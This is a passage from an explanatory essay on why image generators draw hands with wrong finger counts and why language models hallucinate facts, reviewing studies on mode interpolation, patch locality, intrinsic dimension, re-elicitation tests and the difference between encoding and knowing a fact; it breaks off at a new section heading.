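If generators drew hands wrongly only because hands are often small or partly hidden in training photographs, a model trained only on large, clear photographs of hands should draw them correctly. Several groups have trained such models, but their results are easier to understand with some knowledge of how the generators work.

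### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion and many similar generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. To train one, the developer takes a picture x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and has a neural network predict the noise from the mixture. At noise level t, the mixture is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t falls from 1 (no noise) towards 0 (almost nothing but noise). At ᾱ_t = 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the picture plus 0.6 times the noise. Training typically uses 1,000 noise levels.

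To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, and repeats. Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) gives the *score function*, the gradient of the log probability of noisy pictures, which points towards pictures that are more probable at that noise level.

The score can change very suddenly between two groups of training pictures. Suppose each "picture" is a single number and the training set contains only 1 and 2. Near the end of the process, when the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the score at x is approximately

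(m(x) − x) / 0.05²

where m(x) is the average of 1 and 2, weighted by how likely each is to be the number underneath the noise. At x = 1.49, the number 1 has 98% of the weight, so m(x) is 1.02 and the score is −189, a strong push down. At x = 1.51, m(x) is 1.98 and the score is +189, an equally strong push up. Nearly the whole reversal happens within a distance of 0.02, and with less noise it would be sharper still. The exact score therefore sends virtually every starting point to either 1 or 2.

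### Smooth networks and the pictures in between

Aithal and colleagues argue that a neural network can't copy such a jump exactly and learns a smoother version. In the example with 1 and 2, the learned score might be weak over a wider stretch around 1.5. A number that lands there late in the process would get too small a push in either direction and could end up as 1.5, which was never in the training data. They call this *mode interpolation*, where a mode is a cluster of similar training examples. They use "hallucination" to mean any output that would have practically no chance of occurring in the real data. This definition is statistical, so an output can count as a hallucination without stating a falsehood.

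Their simplest test used numbers from three narrow bell curves, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre and should almost never occur. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers and generated 100 million new ones. Some fell between the peaks, but fewer did when the model had more training data or used more denoising steps. When the researchers moved the third peak from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap than in the gap between 1 and 2. In a two-dimensional version with 25 clusters on a grid, the model filled in gaps only between nearest neighbours.

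Because the researchers knew the formula for the three curves, they could then run the same denoising process with the exact score in place of the network's version. This produced no in-between values. This control is the best evidence for mode interpolation because it shows that the error comes from what the network learned, not from the denoising procedure.

A test with pictures used simple black-and-white images, 64 pixels on each side, divided into three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training image therefore had two shapes of the same kind, but about 5% of the images the trained model generated did.

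Averaging the pixels of two pictures, each with one square, would give a faint double exposure, but the model draws two crisp squares. Aithal and colleagues argue that the blending happens in the network's internal representation. They plotted the activity of a middle layer and found that images with one square at the top and one at the bottom lay between images with only a top square and images with only a bottom square. They say this "concretely confirms" interpolation, which seems too strong. The plotting method, t-SNE, reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances, and they didn't repeat the exact-score control for the shapes.

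### Clear photographs of hands

Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of 190 people's hands against a plain white background. The hands weren't small in the frame or hidden behind objects, but the model still drew some with missing fingers and some with six to eight. It didn't produce blurred hands, though blurring might seem a more natural failure for a poorly trained model.

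So small or obstructed hands can't be the only cause. The complexity of the hand remains a possible explanation. A shortage of examples may be another, since 5,000 photographs is a small collection and more data reduced the errors in the test with three peaks.

It also doesn't establish that mode interpolation caused the extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues call six to eight fingers "analogous" to the two squares, and their argument depends mostly on that analogy. They didn't show that six-fingered hands lie between groups of five-fingered ones in the network's representation. They write at one point that the extra fingers demonstrate mode interpolation in real data, but in their conclusion they call this a potential hypothesis.

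Some indirect support comes from a filter they designed. At every step, the predicted noise implies a guess at the finished picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. For ordinary samples, this guess settles down before the process ends. For samples between two clusters it keeps changing, as one would expect from the example with 1 and 2, where a shift from 1.49 to 1.51 moves the best guess from 1.02 to 1.98. The filter measures how much the guess varies over a range of steps and discards the samples that vary most.

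On the three peaks and the shapes, the filter removed 95% of the impossible samples and kept at least 95% of the good ones. On hands, it removed 80% of the bad samples and kept 81% of the good ones, measured on a hand-labelled set of 88 correct and 40 incorrect hands. In a set like that, the filter would reduce the share of bad hands from 31% to about 10%, but it would also discard 17 good pictures. Aithal and colleagues conclude that diffusion models "know" when they hallucinate. This is a generous use of the word, because researchers calculate the variation from outside the model, and an ordinary generator doesn't use it.

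### Pictures assembled from local patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, approach the problem from the opposite direction. They ask why diffusion models produce anything new at all. With 1 and 2 as the only training examples, the exact score produces only 1s and 2s, and the same is true of a training set with a million photographs. For training pictures x₁, x₂ and so on, the exact score is

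s_t(x) = Σ W_i(x) · (√ᾱ_t · x_i − x) / (1 − ᾱ_t)

Each training picture x_i pulls the noisy picture x towards itself with a weight W_i, which is the probability that x is a noisy version of x_i. As x gets closer to one training picture, that picture's weight rises, which pulls x closer still, until that picture has all the weight. A network that achieved its training target perfectly would therefore only copy its training pictures, so anything original in its output must come from falling short of that target.

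(This doesn't contradict the exact-score control. Aithal and colleagues used the score of the bell curves themselves, which allows new numbers close to each peak. Nobody has such a formula for all possible photographs of hands, so the only score one can calculate exactly is that of the training set.)

Kamb and Ganguli think models fall short in a useful way because of two properties of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The update to each pixel depends only on the pixels around it, and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score a network could learn under these two restrictions. The formula stays almost the same, except that small patches replace whole pictures. Each patch of noise moves towards the training patch it most resembles, which can come from any position in any training picture. The result is a mosaic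 in which neighbouring patches fit together but distant ones may be unrelated.

The simplest example has a training set of one completely black picture and one completely white one. A model that learned the score function perfectly could produce only these two pictures. Under the theory, a model that works from patches of 3 by 3 pixels can produce an enormous number of patterns, because it allows any in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it.

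The theory predicts individual pictures, which makes it unusually easy to test. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results. They didn't train the formula on anything, but they did set the patch size at each stage to match the trained networks. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The median was about 0.9 or higher for nearly every combination of network and dataset. (The paper gives slightly different figures in different places. For CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the best result appears as 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95.)

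The trained networks also made errors much like those in generated hands. After training on small pictures of clothing, they drew trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Early on, the update to a pixel depends on a wide area, but in the last stages it depends on a neighbourhood of less than about 5 pixels. Two parts of the picture that are further apart can then both develop into trouser legs, because neither update depends on how many legs there already are.

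The evidence is weaker for the kind of generator people use. Many diffusion models include attention layers, which let distant parts of the picture affect one another directly. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a network of this kind, the median r² fell to 0.77, still clearly better than the 0.48 for the perfect score, which only reproduces training pictures. In the largest group of cases, the attention network seemed to form a recognisable object from the mosaic that the local theory predicted.

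All these tests used pictures about 30 pixels across, and none tested hands. Kamb and Ganguli mention fingers only as a familiar example of the same type of error.

### How often models get the fingers wrong

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025), Fu, Zhou and colleagues measured the error more carefully. They collected 5,050 photographs, each showing exactly five fingers, and used them to fine-tune a model pretrained on celebrity faces. One program then set aside generated hands too distorted to count, and another counted the fingertips on the rest. Between 11% and 16% of all generated hands had the wrong number of fingers, depending on how the researchers ran the denoising process. They ran similar tests on simple shapes and on computer-rendered scenes with at most one mug, one apple and one clock.

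Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, had people judge hands and shapes from other models.

| Study | What the model drew | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aithal and colleagues | Simple shapes | A repeated shape | About 5% |
| Fu and colleagues | Simple shapes | A repeated shape, or none at all | 0.6–3.8% |
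| Sobieski and colleagues | Simple shapes | An impossible image, in the judges' view | 25.8% |
| Fu and colleagues | Mug, apple and clock | A repeated object, or none at all | 5–10% |
| Fu and colleagues | Hands | A wrong number of fingers | 11–16% |
| Sobieski and colleagues | Hands | Deformed, missing or additional fingers | 29.3% |

The error rates for shapes differ by a factor of up to 40 on almost the same task, so the choice of model and denoising method must matter a great deal. A single figure for how often diffusion models miscount wouldn't mean much. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, which all used the same evaluation method, the error rate rises with the complexity of the object. This supports the early idea that anatomy is part of the problem. Their count is lenient, because they treat a hand with two thumbs and three fingers as correct.

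They also found, surprisingly, that extra denoising steps reduced errors in shapes but often increased them in hands. With one fast method, the share of generated hands with a wrong number of fingers rose from 12.95% at 25 steps to 14.55% at 100 steps, while the share too distorted to count fell from 18.06% to 10.63%. Presumably, some hands that would have been too distorted at 25 steps became clear enough to count, and some of these had the wrong number of fingers. As a share of countable hands, the error rate barely changed, from 15.8% to 16.3%, so the extra steps made the pictures clearer without correcting the number of fingers.

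The lowest error rate for hands, about 11%, came from the original and slowest method, which takes 1,000 steps and adds fresh noise at each one. Even very fine steps left many errors, which suggests that the main cause is what the network has learned. Fu and colleagues found similar trends in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large generator that responds to text prompts. In that test, they counted a hand as wrong only if it had six or more fingers, since a real photograph can easily show fewer than five.

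### Which account fits better

Locality and smoothing can each produce impossible outputs without the other, and both may well affect a large generator. Locality can't explain the values that appeared between 1 and 2, because a single number has no patches. Kamb and Ganguli's formula is an exact solution for its patches and involves no smoothing by a trained network, yet it still produces trousers with three legs.

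Giving a network a way to connect distant parts of a picture isn't enough to prevent these errors. Sobieski and colleagues used a network with attention layers, which make such connections possible, for their shapes, and its error rate was the highest of the three studies. This counts against a narrow view being the whole explanation, but it doesn't refute the locality account, because a network may make poor use of its attention layers.

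Sobieski and colleagues offer a third description, which they call complementary to mode interpolation. It uses the *local intrinsic dimension* of a picture, which is the number of independent ways the picture could change slightly and still be something the model might produce. A hand can vary in skin tone or in the angle of the thumb. If the model also lets the number of fingers vary, it has added a dimension that shouldn't exist. In the example with 1 and 2, the correct outputs are two separate points, which allow no variation. A model that also produces the values between them has turned them into a line, which has one dimension too many.

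To estimate this dimension, the researchers add a little noise to a finished picture and measure the model's error in predicting it. The model can't tell noise from a real difference between pictures when the noise falls along a direction in which pictures can legitimately vary, so each such direction adds to the error. On 128 generated hands, this measure distinguished good hands from bad ones better than the filter based on changing guesses.

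They then adjusted the last part of the denoising process to push each suspect picture towards a lower dimension, and the share of bad hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0%. This is stronger evidence than a filter can give, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the error rate changed with it. But it doesn't settle which account is right, because they also show mathematically that the adjustment steers pictures towards peaks of probability, as one would do to prevent mode interpolation.

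Fu and colleagues also tried having the model generate an outline of the hand along with the picture. With one method at 50 steps, this reduced wrong finger counts from 15.99% to 9.66%. A simple outline may make the overall structure easier to learn, which would fit the idea that models attend to details at the expense of the whole. But the new model also had 120,000 training steps, compared with 80,000 for the old one, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement.

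A more direct test would compare networks that differ only in how much of the picture their late updates can use. The locality account predicts fewer extra fingers as that area grows. The mode interpolation account predicts that errors will cluster between poses that are close together, and that training on photographs of the poses in between will reduce these errors.

### Hands in 2026

The obvious errors have become less common in the newest commercial generators, but the evidence for this is mostly informal. Vargas (2026), in *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers and entered the fake premium*, tried Meta Muse, Nano Banana 2 and ChatGPT Images 2.0 and concluded that the obvious failures were fading. DOCMA's German-language article *Bild-KI-Vergleich* tested 16 generators current in early 2026. One task was to show hands in action, with a man eating spaghetti as the standard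 scene. Nano Banana Pro did best and drew realistic hands, but the testers awarded stars by eye, and the article calls the ratings subjective.

More careful studies are less encouraging, though they set harder tasks or used older models. *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 600 images in its main study, generated by Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX from prompts with several people or objects touching and overlapping. Most of the 23 participants whose answers were used had to agree that an image had no noticeable defect, and 154 images met this standard, of which 18 showed people or hands and 136 showed objects or scenes. Each group made up about half of the prompts, so roughly 6% of the pictures of people and hands were judged free of defects, compared with 45% of the rest. These figures don't measure how often finger counts were wrong, because participants could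 report any defect, including an artificial, computer-generated look.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, tested two older open models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, on prompts that included gestures and people touching objects. They report that both still have difficulty with complex anatomy, including faces, limbs and hands. Sobieski and colleagues report a 77.1% error rate for hands from Stable Diffusion XL, but they had searched for a prompt that produced clear errors and judged only 64 images, so the figure is weak evidence of the error rate in ordinary use.

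When image generators fail, they still often fail on hands. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a benchmark built from conspicuous faults in generated images, found that the faults it kept from Midjourney were most often in hands and limbs. Because the benchmark was built from faults, it doesn't show how many images had none.

The best generators now seem to draw a simple hand correctly most of the time, but hands that hold things or touch other hands still seem difficult for them. None of these tests shows which change in data, design or training caused the improvement.

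### The comparison with invented citations

Aithal and colleagues mention language models only briefly, as another kind of system that hallucinates. They experimented only on numbers and images, so any parallel with errors in text is an inference from their work, not one of their results.

The most convincing similarity is that plausible parts form a wrong whole. Each finger on a six-fingered hand may have a good nail, natural creases and the right shadow. Similarly, a language model might cite "Kamb and Ganguli, *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, ICML 2025". The authors, paper and conference all exist, but Kamb and Ganguli didn't write that paper. Checking the parts separately wouldn't reveal either error.

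Some language models make this kind of error for nearly the same reason as Kamb and Ganguli's local networks. The bigram models that Miao and Kearns trained on films chose the year from the genre alone, much as a late denoising step settles one trouser leg without information about the others. The comparison doesn't extend to modern language models. When they write a paper's title, they have access to the authors' names in the text so far, so a wrong title isn't caused by a lack of access to those names.

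Mode interpolation is harder to apply to text. Text consists of separate tokens, and there is no token halfway between "2024" and "2025". But a language model uses continuous numbers internally, and two papers on similar subjects could have similar representations, which might lead it to mix up their titles. This is plausible, and the supposed interpolation between shapes also happens inside the network. However, the three studies of interpolation, miscounting and intrinsic dimension didn't test citations, so it remains a guess.

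### Why a sixth finger is not like a wrong birthday

The comparison fails for errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Nearly every human hand has five fingers, so ten thousand photographs of other people's hands are excellent evidence about the next one, but other people's birthdays don't help predict the next person's. Every photograph in the dataset by Fu and colleagues showed five fingers, so the model's errors were not guesses at a missing fact.

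A wrong finger count is therefore a model inaccuracy. The two accounts of hands match the two forms of model inaccuracy. A network whose updates depend on 5 pixels can't represent a rule about the whole hand, just as a trigram model can't use a word three places back. A network that smooths over a sharp jump has fitted the pattern badly, but more data can improve the fit. A wrong finger count also looks like a failure to generalise, since the model follows the rule in most of the new hands it draws but not all.

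The closest counterpart in text is probably the miscounted Ds in DEEPSEEK. An invented citation falls somewhere in between.

| Error | Does a general rule give the right answer? | Would more examples of other cases help? |
|---|---|---|
| Six-fingered hand | Yes, hands have five fingers | Yes |
| Wrong count of letters | Yes, spell the word and count | Yes |
| Invented citation | Only for the format | They help with the format, but not with who wrote what |
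| Stranger's birthday | No | No |

A model can learn from other citations that a year follows the authors' names, but it can't work out from them what a particular person wrote. It must have stored that or look it up. If the citation appeared often in its training text and the model still gets it wrong, the error is partly due to poor fit, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. If the citation never appeared there, the error is more like the birthday example.

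Another difference is that a language model can write "I don't know" when it is unsure, while an image generator has no ordinary way to avoid drawing a hand except by hiding it, for example in a pocket. The argument that right-or-wrong tests reward guessing therefore has only a loose equivalent for images. Fu and colleagues found that standard measures of image quality are a poor guide to finger counts. On their photographs of hands, better scores on one popular measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, tended to go with more wrong counts. A developer who relied on that measure could improve a model's score without fixing the fingers.

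The error is also the opposite of one made by vision-language models, which tend to report the usual number of legs even when the picture shows an extra one. An image generator with an equally strong bias towards the usual number would draw five fingers every time.

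## The view that the model holds the answer and fails to use it

The vision-language models that miscounted the legs of altered animals had the right number available at an early stage but failed to use it. Several groups of researchers think that many factual errors arise in a similar way, with the model having stored the fact but producing it only in response to some prompts.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, which ocean the Java Trench is in, and it repeatedly gave the correct answer, "Indian Ocean". When they put a request for factual and precise answers before the question, it answered "Pacific Ocean".

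These two answers are not enough to distinguish an access error from a failure to generalise, because either could make the model answer one form of the question correctly and another wrongly. The model has failed to generalise if it gets nearly every new wording wrong, as GPT-3 did with reversed facts. But if it answers correctly in many wordings that its training text is unlikely to contain, it has already generalised the fact, and something about the particular prompt causes the error. More varied training text would help with a failure to generalise, whereas an access error may disappear when the user asks again.

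### Separating ignorance from error

Simhi and colleagues first tested which questions a model could answer. They gave it three sample questions with answers, followed by the test question, and collected six responses. One response used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and the other five used sampling, which picks tokens with some randomness. The researchers treated the model as knowing the answer if all six responses were right and as not knowing it if none were, and they excluded questions with mixed results.

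They then put different text before the questions each model knew the answer to. The table gives the share of these questions that the models got wrong with the text added, as a range across Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, for two sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Text before the question | Wrong answers, TriviaQA | Wrong answers, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| A request for factual and precise answers | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
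| A request for help, in the voice of an invented person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about two students who only need to pass a test, with spelling mistakes | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three other questions with false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The last row is the least surprising, since a model trained to continue text may well continue a list of false answers with another false answer. The first row is more interesting because nothing in the prompt encourages a mistake. However, the first three prompts contained one sample question instead of three, which may explain some of the errors.

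Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the model knew, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of the errors on questions it didn't know. Part of this difference comes from how the questions were selected. The model had already answered the known questions correctly six times out of six, so almost any change to a misleading prompt gave it a good chance of returning to the right answer.

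The errors also varied from model to model. Simhi and colleagues looked at questions to which two models both held the answer, and compared the ones each model got wrong. The overlap was only 0.10–0.36, where 1 would mean identical sets. One would expect more overlap if the questions were confusing or the models had copied the same myths.

### Wrong answers with a high probability

If a model guesses only when it lacks a fact, its wrong answers should usually have low probabilities. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They used the same test for what a model knows, then asked the questions again after the story about the students or after a plea from a child who needs help with a school project. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by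 semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers.

The threshold for each measure was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above it. For Mistral, the probability threshold was 0.5, and about 20% of its errors exceeded it. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

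These percentages are less striking than they seem, because they depend on how many of a model's answers, right or wrong, have a high probability. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 900 answers with a probability of 0.95 and 100 with a probability of 0.5. It will make about 45 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, so nearly half of its errors will be answers with a probability of 0.95.

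The better evidence is that the same high-certainty errors recurred under both prompts more often than chance would predict. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two sets of errors had an overlap of 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Some questions therefore seem to lead the model to a confident wrong answer even though it can also answer them correctly. Making the model abstain whenever its certainty is low will miss these errors. *HACK* (2025) develops this into a scheme that sorts hallucinations by both knowledge and certainty.

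The 2025 paper also found that exact matching had marked some correct answers as errors, for instance when the model used a synonym. Stricter rules removed 10–45% of the supposed hallucinations. The earlier rates of 4–24% may therefore be somewhat too high.

### Asking the same question again

Simhi starts with a question the model can answer and looks for a prompt that makes it fail. Kim and colleagues instead start with a wrong answer and check whether another version of the prompt recovers the right one, which they call a re-elicitation test. The test allows them to rephrase the question, change the instruction or change how the software picks tokens, but not to add information.

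The test gives each wrongly answered question one of three labels, which depend on all the responses together, including the original one.

| Label | Is any response right? | Does any response express doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | Yes |
| Confabulation | No | No |

Kim and colleagues count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressed uncertainty. They apply none of these labels to a question that the model answers correctly at the first attempt, even if the model fails on a later wording of it.

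Suppose a model is asked about the Java Trench and answers "Pacific Ocean". The researchers try "In which ocean does the Java Trench lie?" and "Which ocean contains the Java Trench?", and get the same answer both times, so they initially label the error a confabulation. They then add an instruction that permits "I don't know", and the model abstains, so they change the label to expressed uncertainty. If the next wording produces "Indian Ocean", they change the label again, to semantic illusion.

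An error is labelled a semantic illusion once the model gives one right answer, and later wrong answers don't change the label. It counts as a confabulation only if every response is wrong, so testing more paraphrases can lower the share of confabulations but never raise it. That share is therefore an upper bound on the share of errors for which no prompt would produce the right answer.

The number of paraphrases can matter a good deal. If each paraphrase had an independent 15% chance of producing the right answer, the chance that all ten would fail is about 20% (0.85^10). With thirty paraphrases, it would be below 1%. A rate of 15% is realistic, because Kim and colleagues found that, for the median semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered 17% of paraphrases correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 13%.

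About ten paraphrases of each question were enough. The researchers wrote thirty with the help of an AI system and combined them with several instructions and five ways of picking tokens. The labels from ten paraphrases agreed well with those from all thirty (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Success presumably isn't independent across paraphrases. The answers to some questions are easy to recover and others are hardly ever recovered, so the last twenty paraphrases add little.

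The questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Kim and colleagues labelled them once using three instructions that asked only for an answer, and again with a fourth that allowed "I don't know".

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Answer only, plus one that permits "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

In more than half of these errors, some version of the prompt recovered the right answer. The shares may differ in ordinary use, because the researchers built the dataset to study all the labels. The change in the second row is just as important for the guessing account, because permission to abstain turned most of the confabulations into expressed uncertainty, although a single expression of doubt was enough for that label.

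### What the labels predict

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. When abstaining wasn't allowed, methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied external knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Even these methods did better on semantic illusions, which is odd if confabulations happen simply because the model lacks a fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often didn't contain the fact the model needed.

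One objection is that these results follow from the definitions, since a confabulation is by definition an error that rewording doesn't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original prompt, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This answers only part of the objection, because a method that makes the model answer afresh will sometimes produce the right answer on a semantic illusion simply because the model already gives that answer some of the time. It has little chance of doing so on a confabulation. The labels are still useful for choosing a remedy, but the gap is weak evidence that the two errors have different causes inside the network.

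The detection results don't have this weakness. The uncertainty-based detectors gave the highest average score to answers that expressed uncertainty (0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions), although readers can already see the doubt in those answers. Under one instruction that permitted abstention, few confabulations remained, and the detectors missed half of them. Detectors that used the network's internal activity did better on confabulations than those that relied on doubt in the wording.

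An audit in the same paper suggests that researchers rarely make these distinctions. It covers 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 23% treat detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Kim and colleagues examined 31 of the papers further. They found that 15% of the original 91 concluded that the model needed outside knowledge, including 11% that did so without checking whether a different prompt would fix the error.

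They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Of these, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen chose the difference between lacking knowledge and misapplying it as one of the most important ways to categorise hallucinations, more than chose any other.

### When a name looks familiar

Rewording a prompt can't show what happens inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They propose that the model declines to answer by default. According to a summary of the proposed mechanism in *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, features that respond to a known person or thing suppress this default, which allows the model to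 answer.

Suppose a user asks for the title of a paper by a fairly well-known chemist. Her name is common in the training text, so the familiarity features become active and suppress the model's tendency to decline. But the model may have stored only her field and her university, not the titles of her papers. In that case, it makes up a plausible title. If the user had asked about someone unknown, the model would have declined to answer.

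This could help to explain why invented references so often have real authors. It also adds to the view that models guess where facts are missing. Post-training may well teach a model to abstain, but if abstention depends on whether a *name* is familiar, the model will still guess about people it has partly learned about.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders to find *directions*, or combinations of internal numbers, in the network's activity. Some directions are active when the model can recall facts about an athlete or a film, and others when it can't.

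They then changed the strength of these directions while the model was running. This could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about unknown things when it would otherwise have declined, so the directions affect whether it answers. The researchers had found the directions in the base model, but the same directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training linked refusal to a form of recognition that pretraining had already produced.

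The experiments also indicate how a stored fact might fail to reach the answer. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some of them normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that the directions disrupt these heads. When they made the model refuse a question about something it knew, they in effect caused an access failure.

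The chemist's invented title is a guess at a fact the model never stored, not an access error, and the failure is that the model didn't abstain. The interventions don't show how many ordinary hallucinations begin this way, because a signal that changes an answer when researchers amplify it can still have little effect in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues ran their tests only in English.

### Could the right answer be luck?

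A model that gives one right answer in many attempts may have done so by chance. If a model had no stored information about the Java Trench and picked one of the five oceans at random each time, the chance of at least one right answer in ten paraphrases would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The re-elicitation test would usually label the error a semantic illusion, even though the model had no stored fact to use.

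A model is less likely to guess the right answer by luck when there are more plausible answers, but more likely to do so when it gets more attempts. Thirty paraphrases, three instructions and five ways of picking tokens make 450 combinations. Even for a stranger's birthday, 450 independent random guesses would include the right date about 71% of the time. Real models tend to repeat the same wrong answer, so lucky guesses should be rarer than this. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't hint at the right answer, but that check doesn't rule out luck.

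Comparing the success rate with chance would help show whether a model holds the answer. A model that names the right ocean in 15% of attempts has done no better than random guessing. But if it names the right author of an obscure novel in 15% of attempts, luck is very unlikely to explain it, because there are thousands of possible authors.

Simhi's requirement of six right answers out of six is stricter, but the six responses aren't independent because they all come from the same kind of prompt. A model that always guesses "Indian Ocean" when asked about a trench would pass the test for the Java Trench.

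*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) offers a different reply to the objection. Its experiments used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to strengthen the model's own rare correct answers until it gave them reliably. The paper describes this as better access to stored knowledge rather than new knowledge. But rewarding a lucky guess would also teach the model the right answer, so the improvement is evidence of stored facts only if it extends to questions on which the model was never rewarded.

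### What it means for a model to know a fact

The studies disagree about what counts as having the answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives each possible answer a score, pairs every right answer with every wrong one, and measures how often the right answer scores higher, regardless of which answer the model writes. If there are two right answers ("NYC" and "New York City") and three wrong ones, there are six pairs, and a model that ranks five of them correctly gets 5/6.

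An external score uses the probabilities the model gives to an answer's tokens. The internal score comes from a simple classifier, trained on a separate set of questions to predict from the network's activity whether an answer is right. The test covered three small models and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The internal score ranked answers better than the external one in every model, by 40% on average, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

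They also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. In 9% of cases, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in any sample. Sampling alone could never qualify such an error as a semantic illusion under Kim's test. The test can therefore lead us to mistake a lucky guess for knowledge or overlook a fact the model has stored.

However, a stored trace isn't obviously knowledge. Researchers trained the classifier on labelled examples, and the model doesn't use it when it answers. Suppose someone recognises a former neighbour's name on a list but could never have recalled it unprompted. She has retained something, but most people would hesitate to say that she knew the name.

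*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can complete the fact in its original Wikipedia passage or answer a question placed in that passage. It *knows* the fact only if it also correctly answers four questions, two in each direction, in different wordings.

| Source | What the model must do | What this establishes |
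|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Give a right answer under at least one condition | The knowledge is accessible |
| Simhi and colleagues | Give six right answers out of six | The model knows the answer |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Rank every right answer above every wrong one | The model has perfect knowledge, by that scoring method |
| Calderon and colleagues | Usually succeed on at least one of two tasks in the original passage | The model encodes the fact |
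| Calderon and colleagues | Usually succeed on all four separate questions | The model knows the fact |

Suppose a model answers "Oasis" to three of ten wordings of "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Under Kim's criterion, the model has accessible knowledge if its original answer was wrong. The case would probably fall into the middle group that Simhi left out, and Calderon would deny that the model knows the fact. They disagree largely about what "know" means, since all three could accept the same record of answers.

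Calling a mistake an access error requires only that other versions of the prompt recover the right answer more often than chance, not that the stronger claim is true. Kim and colleagues use "knowledge" loosely, and treat their labels as a diagnosis under the tested conditions, not as a fixed property of the model.

Calderon's results are the best evidence that large models still fail to recall facts they have encoded. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of them, but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Rare facts were almost as likely to be encoded as popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for rare facts. Models also did worse on reversed questions, except when they could choose the answer from a list. This suggests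 that part of what looks like the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. Encoding a fact requires passing only one of two tasks, while knowing it requires passing all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would encode 99% of facts but know only 66%. This can't be the whole explanation, because real successes aren't independent and the failures cluster on rare facts and reversed questions. But the gap between the two percentages still overstates how much the model has stored and can't use.

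The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training text, so models may have encoded a much smaller share of facts from more obscure sources.

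## The view that errors and correct answers come from one process

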